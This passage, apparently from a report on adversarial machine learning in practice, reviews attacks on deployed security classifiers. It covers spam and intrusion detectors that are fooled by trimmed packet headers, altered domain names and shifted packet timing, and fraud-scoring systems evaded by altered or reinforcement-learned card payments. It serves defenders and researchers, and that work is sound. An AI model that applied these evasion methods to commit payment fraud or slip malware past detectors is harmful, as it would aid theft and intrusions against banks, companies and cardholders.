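If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. For a model with 95 percent accuracy, when 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust version is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, which keeps its accuracy above 94.05 percent. Robust training also takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, so the acceptable loss is even smaller. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model would cost most companies more than it saves.

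Equal costs are a convenient assumption, but according to the paper, a successful attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the same equation allows the robust model to lose up to 8.7 points. For a spam filter, the ratio depends on the message. An unwanted advertisement in the inbox does almost no harm, while a fake invoice that an employee pays can cost far more than a misfiled newsletter. The equation therefore gives no general answer for mail, and a company would first have to decide which attacks it cares about.

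Instead of a robust model, Raff and colleagues recommend changes to the system around the model that make attacks rarer or less useful:

- Put a barrier in front of the model, such as registration with a credit card.
- Add handwritten rules that are hard to get around.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack prepared against the old version may fail against the new one.
- Have people check a random sample of the model's decisions.

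A mail service has to accept mail from strangers, so it can't ask every sender for a credit card. Frequent updates, like those to Proofpoint's second engine, suit it better. Random checks are useful almost anywhere because they put an upper limit on p, the share of decisions that involve an attack. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no attack, p is very probably below 0.1 percent, since a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. If missed attacks and ordinary errors are equally harmful, a robust model that loses even a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy would then not be worthwhile. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise an attack.

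Raff and colleagues applied their approach to eight published cases. They saw no particular need for a remedy to the Proofpoint attack, because it had left several other parts of the detection system untouched. That claim comes from Proofpoint's own response, and no outside test has confirmed it. They judged the Cylance case differently because anyone could buy the product and take the model apart, and a robust model was one of the few defences that could have helped.

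They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, regardless of the general calculation. If a company improves only its conventional security, they expect that an attack on the model "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". The advice to wait is therefore temporary, and a company that follows it has to notice when it no longer applies.

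### How much the records miss

That is difficult because few organisations record such attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weaker evidence that the attacks are rare than they appear, because they depend on how reports get into the database.

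Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and updated the comparison in July 2026. The largest had more than 16,600 entries, but few of the collections focus on security. Most rely on published articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. Journalists can write about a chatbot that insults customers, but they can't see an email that gets past a filter. The company may not notice it either, and has little reason to disclose it if it does.

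Counting only events that cause harm lowers the number of incidents further. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the system's security and leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. The phishing pages that fooled one image classifier but not the rest of the product would probably not qualify, although they show that attackers were trying to evade detection.

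Surveys can uncover unpublished cases. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3 percent) had seen somebody circumvent an AI-based system or workflow. When asked what had happened, only five described what the researchers classed as an attack on a model. Six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine left the answer blank or were too vague to classify.

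Three of the five cases were evasion and two were poisoning, and none of the descriptions suggests that anyone calculated a gradient. In one evasion case, job seekers tried to game a recruitment system. In the other two, self-driving cars misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

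The survey probably missed some attacks. One participant, answering a different question, reported that users tried out various comments to find out what would trigger the company's spam and abuse classifiers, then shared the results to help others get past them. This is a black-box attack by trial and error, but it is not among the five attacks the survey counted.

Grosse and colleagues also asked participants which attacks they considered relevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 answers, was that nobody outside the organisation could access the training data. That is reasonable for a hospital that uses its own clinical studies, but not for a spam filter that learns from the public's reports. Only 15 of the 139 participants worked in IT security, so the survey can't show how often companies that run such filters are attacked.

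Whether people report an attack also depends on whether they can recognise one. Someone who has never heard of evasion is likely to attribute a missed phishing page to an imperfect model. Only 28.7 percent of the participants claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 24 percent of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types of attack, and argues that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

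More recent surveys haven't settled the matter. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the people who build models are not the ones who look for attacks, but a sample of 12 is far too small to establish it.

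Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a much larger survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. Sixty-three percent of the practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives and difficulty with new threats. This figure includes failures of every kind, not only those caused by manipulation. Some of the missed threats may have been new only because an attacker had altered them to get through, but a security team would have to investigate each one to find out.

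## Intrusion detection in network traffic

An attacker who has stolen a password or got a malicious file past the mail scanner still has to communicate with the victim's computers. A network intrusion detector monitors this traffic and raises an alarm when it resembles an attack. Researchers have often fooled machine-learning detectors in the laboratory. In 2020 Palo Alto Networks, a large maker of firewalls, fooled a stand-in for one of its own detectors. But apparently nobody has published a test that altered traffic to deceive the classifier in a named commercial product.

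### Packets, flows and alarms

Data crosses a network in packets. Each has a header with delivery information, and most also carry content. A detector can examine the packets or work from flows, which are summaries of connections. A flow records how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and how much time passed between packets. These figures are available even when the content is encrypted. Many detectors calculate them for fixed periods, called windows, instead of for whole connections.

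Older detectors look for signatures of known attacks. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, writes that such methods do not reliably detect unknown malware traffic, and that deep-learning models can also identify modified or incomplete packets from malware such as Emotet. Like the classifiers in mail and antivirus products, these models can recognise variants of the attacks in their training data but may miss an entirely new kind of attack.

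An anomaly detector learns what is normal on a network and flags whatever differs from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary traffic and then reproduce it. It reproduces unfamiliar traffic less accurately, so the size of the error can serve as a suspicion score. This can reveal new kinds of attack, but it may also flag harmless traffic, such as that from a new backup program.

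Some products block suspicious traffic, while others only send an alarm to an analyst. With the second kind, an attack can succeed even if the classifier detects it, because the analyst may ignore the alarm.

### Two intrusions in 100,000 events

In the earlier mail example, one attachment in a thousand was malicious. Intrusions can be much rarer. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that logs 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

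P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)].

Here P(I) is 0.00002, P(A|I) is the share of intrusions the detector catches, and P(A|¬I) is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. The table shows the result for three false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms, if the detector catches every intrusion | Real alarms, if it catches 70 percent |
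|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

A tenfold increase in the false-alarm rate changes these shares much more than missing almost a third of the intrusions does. The operator therefore has good reason to choose a high threshold, as the mail service does.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) is the classic explanation of why learned detectors were common in research but rare in practice. One of their central arguments was that errors are more serious in intrusion detection than in online shopping, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, while a bad product recommendation does little harm. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, and that ordinary traffic varies too much for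 a stable definition of normal.

Frequent false alarms may also make analysts worse at their job. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated alarms, 32 percent of which were real. Participants who had practised on alarms that were 52 percent real caught more threats, and mistook less harmless traffic for threats, than those who had practised on alarms that were 12 percent real. At Axelsson's middle false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would be close to 12 percent.

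Even a correct alarm may not need a response. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts from a working security operations centre and distinguished the three cases in the title. An alarm about a failed attempt is correct, but it still takes up an analyst's time.

### Palo Alto Networks' two experiments

Malware usually contacts its operator to receive orders and deliver stolen data. This command-and-control traffic often looks like ordinary web browsing. According to MITRE ATLAS, researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested a deep-learning detector for it, based on a published design and trained on the headers of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packets. The detector caught about 99 percent of the malicious headers and wrongly flagged about 0.01 percent of the harmless ones, which would be about 3,300 false alarms in 33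 million harmless headers.

The researchers then removed optional header fields not typically used in control traffic, checked the model's output and adjusted the headers until the model misclassified them. The model had rated known malicious headers as malicious with more than 99 percent confidence, but it rated the altered ones as harmless with more than 80 percent confidence. The test shows that evasion was possible but not how often it would work, because the record doesn't include how many headers were altered or what share succeeded. A monotone classifier would offer no guarantee against this attack because the attack removes material.

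According to the MITRE ATLAS record, the researchers attacked a replica of the company's malware detection system, although the record lists the system itself as the target. They had trained the replica on data similar to the production model's, and it performed about as well. The altered headers might also have fooled the production model, but the record includes no such test.

The second experiment dealt with domain names. Defenders could block malware that always contacted the same address, so some malware uses a domain generation algorithm, which calculates many possible names. The malware's operator needs to register only a few of them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Dynamic Resolution* lists many examples, including ShadowPad, whose domain names depend on the day of the month. A detector can estimate from the letters in a name whether a program generated it.

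The researchers tested a publicly available neural network for this task on about 50 million names from 64 families of malware. Its accuracy was above 70 percent for only 16 families. Inserting a single string into each name cut the detection rate to below 25 percent for all 16. The detector was already fairly weak on the other 48 families, so their operators had less need to disguise the names.

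Here too, the catalogue lists a Palo Alto Networks module as the target, although the experiment used a public research model. The company says in the original record (uploaded by keithmanville, 2020, in *added palo alto case-studies*) that the change can evade almost all detectors of this type, but it gives results for only one.

The change is easy for a criminal to make. The malware and its operator only have to apply the same rule, and no victim has to find the name convincing. Unit 42 found criminals doing something similar with 178 domains whose names looked like combinations of dictionary words with typing errors. One actor had registered 444,898 other domains that redirected visitors to them. Unit 42 suspects that the errors were meant to evade detection. Misspelling a name, like blurring a logo on a phishing page, takes no knowledge of the classifier.

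### Traffic that can exist

A whole connection is harder to disguise because its features depend on one another. Suppose a flow of 20 packets carries 4,000 bytes, an average of 200 bytes per packet, and the detector would accept the flow if the average were 500. A researcher who changes only the average creates a flow that can't exist, because 20 packets averaging 500 bytes would carry 10,000 bytes rather than 4,000.

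A real attacker could pad the packets until they added up to 10,000 bytes. That would raise the transfer rate to 1,000 bytes per second, which might look suspicious too. Spreading the packets over 25 seconds would bring the rate back to 400, but the attack would take two and a half times as long. The delay would hardly affect malware that reports to its operator once an hour, but an attack meant to overload a server with requests may stop working.

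An attacker often controls only one end of the connection. Someone attacking a company's web server, for example, can choose the requests but has much less influence on the size and timing of the replies. Command-and-control traffic is easier to disguise because the attacker supplies the programs at both ends.

Researchers call changes to the numbers given to the classifier feature-space attacks, and changes to the actual traffic problem-space attacks. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) points out that an attacker needs full control of the machine-learning component to change the numbers directly. Allison Bishop's objection about driverless cars also applies to an attacker with that much control.

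An attack calculated on a classifier's input features can guide a real attack, but converting the altered feature values back into packets is difficult. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion* (2020) notes that there is no established method for this, and that having to build real packets limits which features an attacker can change. In its experiment on encrypted control traffic, calculated feature values were therefore treated separately from crafted traffic, and a proxy (a program that relays the connection) was used to produce longer flows.

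In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026), researchers calculated changes to network traffic that would fool an autoencoder. Saving the altered traffic as ordinary packet files and reading it back in weakened or erased those changes. The researchers also developed two methods for detecting such attacks, but they tested one on the recovered files and the other on the calculated values in memory, so the second result is less informative about real traffic.

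The same caution applies to many published success rates. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of malicious flows towards the average of harmless ones, within plausible limits, and acknowledges that an attacker might not be able to produce the resulting flows. Its test does include harmless traffic, which other studies often mistakenly omit. Without harmless traffic, every alarm is correct, so a test can't measure false positives.

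*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that even existing attacks on real packets lack a check that the altered traffic still does harm. Without that check, an experiment may count a broken attack as a successful evasion. The criticism is fair, but "impractical" is too strong for some kinds of traffic, since misspelling a domain name or leaving out an unused header field is easy. The criticism applies best to attacks that have to change many connected features at once.

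When an attacker can change the real traffic, researchers can measure the overhead those changes add. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) calculates it by adding the extra delay and the extra traffic, each relative to the original. The overhead was higher when the attack had to move the features further. It is the distance in Kantchelian's optimal evasion problem, measured in time and bandwidth.

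### Changing only the timing

An attack published in October 2026 avoids most of these constraints by leaving the packets' contents and order unchanged. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studied industrial-network detectors that calculate their features separately for each time window. If such a detector flags any ten-second window with more than 50 packets, an attack with 56 packets in one window and 20 in the next would trigger an alarm. Slightly delaying the last eight packets of the first window, so that they arrive in the second, would change the counts to 48 and 28, both under the limit.

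The real detectors used many features and had no such simple limit, but the attack uses the same idea. It moves packets across the nearest window boundary, keeping each shift within the normal variation of the attacker's own traffic so that the new timing doesn't stand out. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector or to send it test inputs, but does have to estimate the length and starting point of the windows. This is easier because common tools use only a few default lengths.

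An attack that doesn't need to query the classifier has a considerable advantage on a network, because an intruder usually can't see whether a test has sent an analyst an alarm, and every test risks exposing the intrusion. A spammer, by contrast, can send test messages to their own account and see which arrive.

Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack on a random forest, a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network, using two public collections of industrial traffic. It reduced detection of the attack categories that sent enough packets for the shifts to matter and left detection of the others almost unchanged. A query-based attack evaded the detectors more often but needed many queries for each window. The researchers had trained all three detectors themselves, and none was in use at a working factory. Varying the window boundaries at random would probably make the attack harder, because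 the attacker could no longer reliably estimate where they fall.

Another 2026 study, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, made small changes to attack traffic in networks of connected devices. The altered traffic was still valid and preserved the logic of the attack, but it evaded the detector with high probability, again without knowledge of the detector's internals.

Researchers have studied many combinations of attack and detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compares eight attacks, fifteen detection models and three defences, all on one public dataset. More such comparisons can show which detectors are weaker, but not how a product performs on a company's network.

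### A contest against commercial detectors

The closest thing to a public test of deployed products is a contest in which professional intruders tried to avoid detection. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 teams (52 participants) identical copies of a company network connected to a simulated industrial plant, with realistic weaknesses such as badly configured accounts. Teams had to take over the office network or put the plant into an unsafe state, and they received penalty points for every alarm they triggered.

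The contest's organisers used two free detectors and two commercial ones, in seven configurations. One product of each type monitored the network and the other monitored the computers. Before the contest, the organisers confirmed that their specially adjusted versions of the free detectors caught every attack they had planned. Eight teams took control of the office network, and one reached the industrial objective unaided. Of the 32 attack techniques used, 11 triggered no alarm in any configuration. The contestants could see alarms almost immediately and change their methods, which real intruders usually can't do.

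For three of the teams, the researchers also checked whether each alarm was real. The ranges below cover those teams and all configurations of each product.

| Detector | What it monitors | False alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wazuh (free) | Computers | 68–95% |
| Suricata (free) | Network | 0–14% |
| Commercial product A | Computers | 0% |
| Commercial product B | Network | 22–33% |

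Kern and colleagues say that more than 90 percent of the free detectors' alarms were false, but this is true only of Wazuh, and only for two of the three teams. They add that the commercial products missed more attacks than the free ones. The network had very little ordinary user activity, so the share of false alarms could be considerably higher in a real company.

The contest shows that skilled people can get past deployed detectors, but not that adversarial examples fool them. The intruders relied largely on stolen credentials and configuration mistakes. They could stay unnoticed by acting like legitimate users, without altering traffic to exploit a classifier. The paper doesn't explain how much product B relies on machine learning, and the contest excluded detectors that rely only on anomalies.

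Some companies whose products would have been more relevant declined to take part. Darktrace and ExtraHop said their anomaly detectors need about 500 devices to learn what is normal, far more than the 13 servers each team had. Corelight had concerns about the evaluation process, IronNet cited the cost, and two other vendors didn't reply. Licence terms prevented the researchers from naming the two commercial products they tested.

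Without such tests, nobody outside these companies can say how well their classifiers resist deliberate evasion. A 90 percent evasion rate against a research model may be an overestimate for a product with other layers of defence, or an underestimate for one that its maker has never tested against evasion. A vendor's claim that its detector is robust is equally hard to check.

### What the defences cost

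A defender can start with features that are hard for an attacker to change. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by how easily an attacker can change it. The length of the longest packet the attacker sends is a poor choice, for instance, because the attacker can change it by padding one packet. But an easily changed feature may still help to recognise the many attackers who don't change it. If leaving such features out raised the false-alarm rate at Axelsson's site from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 67 percent to at most 17 percent.

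Another option is to add a second detector that looks for signs of manipulation. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* reports that such a detector caught most of the paper's altered traffic and left the original detector's performance unchanged. A second detector can also raise false alarms of its own. The July study of autoencoders describes running extra detectors either on only the traffic the first has passed or on all traffic at the same time as the first. Either way, traffic passes only if every detector accepts it.

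Suppose two detectors at Axelsson's site each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If either can raise an alarm, there will be about 200 false alarms a day instead of 100, and only 1 percent of alarms will be real. If an alarm requires both, there will be one false alarm every ten days, but an attacker will have to fool only one detector. Letting either detector raise an alarm therefore gives more protection, but it also gives analysts more false alarms to check unless the second detector is very accurate.

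Palo Alto Networks has also used adversarial training. Its Unit 42 team describes a detector for command-and-control traffic from PowerShell Empire, a tool for authorised attacks, trained on both real and AI-generated traffic. The company says the detector will effectively counter attempts at evasion. The company's earlier experiments give a reason to build such a detector, but hardened antivirus models were still vulnerable to changes absent from their training, so an outside test of this detector would need to include changes it was not trained on.

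Evidence from the computers themselves also helps, because it doesn't depend on what the traffic looks like. Software on a computer can record which program opened a connection, who started the program and what it did next. Palo Alto Networks recommends combining these records with network data and describes a case in which malware imitated legitimate software and used valid domains but eventually produced other anomalies. In the StealthCup contest, the commercial product that monitored computers raised no false alarms in the three cases checked, whereas up to a third of the commercial network detector's alarms were false.

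An intruder also has to avoid detection more than once. *DeepRed* (2025) criticises earlier studies for making unrealistic assumptions about attackers and concentrating on altered traffic flows, and it tests detectors over several stages of an attack. An intruder with an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed at each of five independent stages has a 33 percent chance of getting through all five. The stages are not independent if the same detector checks them all and has the same weakness each time, which is another reason to add evidence from the computers themselves. But many industrial controllers and household devices can't run monitoring software, so the network detector may be the only one they have.

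## Payment fraud scoring

A bank has to accept or refuse a card payment while the customer waits, so programs make almost all of these decisions. Banks run their own classifiers or buy risk scores from card networks such as Visa and Mastercard or payment processors such as Stripe. Paladini (2023) points out that only a small fraction of the research on adversarial attacks and defences deals with fraud detection. Tests on working systems are rarer still. In one such test, reported in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Sony submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in daily use, and it accepted six without human review.

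### How a payment gets its score

A payment request contains details such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, which *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) calls raw features. These reveal little by themselves, because a payment that is ordinary for one cardholder may be strange for another. The system therefore looks up earlier payments made with the same card and at the same terminal (the shop's card reader or its online equivalent). From these it calculates aggregated features, such as the card's average payment over 30 days or the number of payments in the past 24 hours.

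Suppose a thief makes a €300 payment with each of two stolen cards at the same electronics shop. The first card's average payment is €280, so the amount looks normal. The second card's average is €30, so €300 is ten times the usual amount. A thief who knows neither average can't tell which card is safer to use. Lowering the second payment to €60 helps, but it is still twice the average. Each attempt also adds to the day's payment count, so the next one may look more suspicious.

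A classifier, often a tree ensemble, turns the raw and aggregated features into a risk score. Hand-written rules run alongside it and can catch a payment that the classifier would accept.

Cartella and colleagues say that operators tune the decision threshold to their business needs and usually set it far below 0.5. A threshold this low doesn't make the system strict. Because frauds are rare, a classifier trained on real payments gives nearly all payments a score close to zero. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent and the score is an accurate probability, a payment that scores 0.2 is a hundred times as likely to be fraudulent as the average one, but it is still probably genuine.

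Analysts check only the most suspicious payments. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) draws on work with a large Italian bank whose analysts could review between 1 and 5 percent of transactions. An altered payment, unlike an altered photograph, doesn't have to look natural to a person, because if it scores low enough, nobody looks at it until the cardholder complains.

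### Forty-four altered transactions

For the test on the production system, Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker had obtained the training data but didn't know what kind of model the system used. They trained a surrogate model on the data, used it to alter fraudulent transactions, and submitted the 44 altered transactions to the production system. The system gave 35 of them (80 percent) a lower risk score than the original transaction. It rated six (13.6 percent) as safe and accepted them automatically.

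The researchers withheld everything else about the system because they feared the details would help criminals. They don't identify the business, the kind of transaction, the fields they changed or the sums involved. They also don't say how many of the 44 originals the system would have accepted unaltered, so some of the six may not have needed the alterations. Even if all six did, the sample is small. If the 44 are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 27 percent.

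The assumption about training data matters even more. Cartella and colleagues defend it on the principle that each layer of a system should be secure even if the others fail. That is a sensible way to test a classifier, but the result then describes an attack by an insider or a thief with a leaked database. Lunghi and colleagues consider labelled fraud data very hard for most attackers to get. However, the Sony researchers thought they could raise the success rate by aiming for lower scores on the surrogate, which would leave more room for differences between it and the target model.

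The paper reports no repair to the production system. The researchers had begun to survey possible defences.

### One field in a loan application

To show how the method works, Cartella and colleagues used a public collection of 1,000 German loan applications, 300 of which had been rejected as too risky. They treated the rejected applications as frauds. But being a credit risk is not the same as committing fraud, and the share of payments that are fraudulent is far below 30 percent at any bank.

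The researchers trained an ensemble of boosted trees and chose its threshold using separate validation data. Before they adjusted the threshold, the model caught 38.1 percent of the risky applications. With a threshold of 0.192, it caught 95.2 percent, but more than half of the applications it flagged were good.

The model rejected one application with a score of 0.275. Changing only the applicant's checking account status lowered the score to 0.127, and the model accepted the application. The dataset's code for the status changed from a balance of less than 200 marks to no checking account. A bank that held the account would know this was false. The researchers barred the attack from changing four fields, including age and credit history, but let it change the account status, and the example depends on that choice.

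Standard attack software, written for image classifiers, failed completely at first because it stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, when the model would still have rejected the application. Once the researchers gave the software the real threshold, all three methods they tried succeeded on every application. Many of the altered values were impossible, up to 87 percent with one method, so the researchers made the software correct each value to one that the form could contain. They also steered it away from fields that an employee would probably check, which cut changes to those fields from 592 to 214 with one method. The success rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, even when the software was barred from changing the four fields.

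These constraints made the attack more realistic without making it less successful, but the researchers could query this model as often as they liked. Their 13.6 percent success rate on the production system came from a different use with different data, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that laboratory success rates would hold at a bank.

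### Learning with stolen cards

FRAUD-RLA is an attack for someone who has stolen cards but no training data. Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment x into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u).

The attacker controls some features of the payment (x_c), such as the amount, and knows but can't change others (x_k), such as the type of card. The attacker doesn't know the features in x_u, which include the card's payment history. The payment goes through only if both the rules and the classifier accept it.

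The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each card, the program takes the known features, chooses the controllable ones and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the system accepts the payment and 0 if not. Unlike private tests on an antivirus product, every test here is a real fraud attempt, and the attacker may lose the card if the payment is refused. The program therefore has to balance trying new patterns against repeating those that have worked.

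The researchers tested the attack on a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that refused any payment with a feature value in the most extreme 10 percent. The table shows the average share of payments accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. In the simulated data, the attacker neither knew nor controlled the card's and terminal's history. In the data from real European card payments, the attacker did not know half of the features and knew but could not change another quarter.

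| Data and classifier | Frauds missed without an attack | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real payments, random forest | 9% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real payments, neural network | 10% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

In the simulated data, the hidden history protected the random forest well. The attacker's average success rate over 4,000 attempts was 28 percent, but it rose to 75 percent when the attacker could set every feature. The hidden history did not protect the neural network, although the network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds as the forest. Perhaps a very favourable value in a feature the attacker controls can outweigh a suspicious history, much as padding does in malware detectors.

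Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The simplified engine had no investigators who might block a card later, and no limit on how often the attacker could try. The reward ignored the amount, so a payment of €5 counted as much as one of €500. The features in the real data had been anonymised to protect the cardholders, so the researchers had to pick at random which ones the attacker controlled. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not an immediate threat to any real system.

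The researchers also balanced the data so that half of the payments were fraudulent, a simplification that worked against the attacker. On the simulated data, the random forest's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 percent of genuine payments. Among 500,000 payments with 1,000 frauds, it would flag more than 20,000 genuine ones to catch about 820 frauds. Most banks would find that unacceptable and raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would let more frauds through with or without an attack.

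The number of attempts needed is a serious obstacle only against the forest. When the attacker controlled every feature, the forest refused about 255 of the first 300 payments, and the attacker needed thousands more attempts to raise the average success rate to 75 percent. The neural network, with the history hidden, refused only about 60 of the first 300, a loss that a gang with a few hundred stolen cards could absorb.

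### BankSealer

A criminal who has taken over a victim's online banking can see the victim's past transfers. BankSealer, developed at the Politecnico di Milano, ranks online bank transfers so that analysts can check the most suspicious first. Two studies by its developers tested it against criminals who used banking trojans, malware that can read a customer's past transfers and make new ones.

In the 2018 study, the attacker knew how BankSealer worked and had the customer's history. The recipient's account and the victim's internet address were fixed, so the attacker could choose only the amount and the time. BankSealer multiplies the amount by a measure of how unusual the transfer is for that customer:

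risk = amount × anomaly.

A separate check limits the customer's total spending to μ + σ, the average plus one standard deviation, and sets similar limits on the number of transfers per day and month. It protects customers with irregular spending least. If a customer transfers €1,500 in an average month with a standard deviation of €400, the limit is €1,900, and an attacker can take about €400 in an ordinary month without exceeding it. If the standard deviation is €3,000 instead, the attacker can take €3,000.

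The most cautious attacker aimed for the lower half of the ranking and submitted only 1 percent of the frauds the attack software generated. By reviewing the top 1 percent of transfers, analysts caught 19 percent of these frauds against customers with enough history to build a good profile, but only 5 percent when less active customers were included. Reviewing the top 5 percent raised these figures to 100 percent and 30 percent. To catch every fraud against all customers, analysts had to review the top 11 percent, about 8,000 transfers, which was more than the bank's staff could handle.

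Carminati and colleagues estimate that the attacker's caution in submitting so few frauds reduced the amount stolen about a hundredfold. A detector that misses most of these frauds may still prevent much of the loss by forcing the attacker to steal less.

### Losses in euros

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested BankSealer and five other detectors against an attacker who didn't know how they worked. The attacker had an older set of transfers from the same bank and one month of each victim's history, about 18 transfers on average.

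Methods from image research may produce feature values that do not correspond to any real transfer, a problem that also arises with network traffic. When the researchers assumed an insider who could enter these values directly, two such methods fooled the model they were built on about 99 percent of the time, but only 16 percent of their examples also fooled another model. For the main attack, the researchers therefore proposed real transfers, worked out the features that the bank would calculate, and submitted only the transfers that a surrogate random forest accepted.

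The table shows the results when the attacker tried to make five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, €24 million in all. The surrogate rejected about 30 percent of these transfers before they reached the bank.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Submitted frauds that escaped | Victims with at least one fraud detected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m |
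| BankSealer | 12% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m |
| Autoencoder and random forest, trained with analysts' feedback | 90% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m |
| Boosted trees | 94% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m |
| Neural network | 87% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 46% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m |

The random forest missed 4 percent of the ordinary frauds and 62 percent of the altered ones, and it was still the best of the six classifiers. The boosted trees did only slightly better than the neural network. All the frauds were synthetic, because the bank's data contained no known frauds. Bank staff helped design the ordinary ones, but nobody could check how well they matched real fraud.

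BankSealer's result is weak evidence about adversarial attacks, because the system caught only about one in eight ordinary frauds. The researchers had kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted foreign transactions. In the 2018 tests, BankSealer had caught up to 98 percent of large fraudulent transfers to foreign accounts, but only 45 percent of those made from a customer's hijacked session to a domestic account. A criminal with an accomplice in the same country could therefore often avoid detection without knowing anything about the classifier.

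The loss estimates are probably too high, at least for the better detectors, because they include every transfer that escaped detection, even if the bank detected another one from the same customer. A bank that froze the account at the first detection would stop any later transfers. Carminati and colleagues also think the attack would be hard to use in practice, since banks guard their data closely and the random forest detected at least one fraud against most victims.

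When the attacker knew everything about the detector, all submitted frauds escaped detection in every test. Against the random forest and BankSealer, the attacker had to hold back many more transfers to achieve this. Losses fell slightly with the random forest, to €7.7 million, and from €11.7 million to €5.3 million with BankSealer. Against the neural network, the boosted trees and logistic regression, the attacker could submit more transfers, and losses rose to between €17.6 million and €23.2 million.

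### Which fields the attacker can change

Both FRAUD-RLA and the 2020 study favour random forests over neural networks, but tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in the digit benchmark. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the type of model isn't the most important factor. It tested attacks on boosted trees, a neural network and a combination of models, using four public datasets. It measured how well each model still ranked frauds above genuine cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of frauds in the data.

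Under a black-box attack on a dataset of online payments, the boosted trees scored 0.037 and the neural network 0.109. Since 3.5 percent of those payments were fraudulent, the trees did no better than chance. The trees did better than the network on simulated card payments, scoring 0.109 to its 0.003, and on loan applications.

Many of the altered records were impossible, such as a payment on a card that was part Visa and part Mastercard. When Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, the boosted trees did better on the online payments too, scoring 0.548 against 0.432. But a real attacker would produce valid records from the start, so discarding invalid ones afterwards makes a model look safer than it is.

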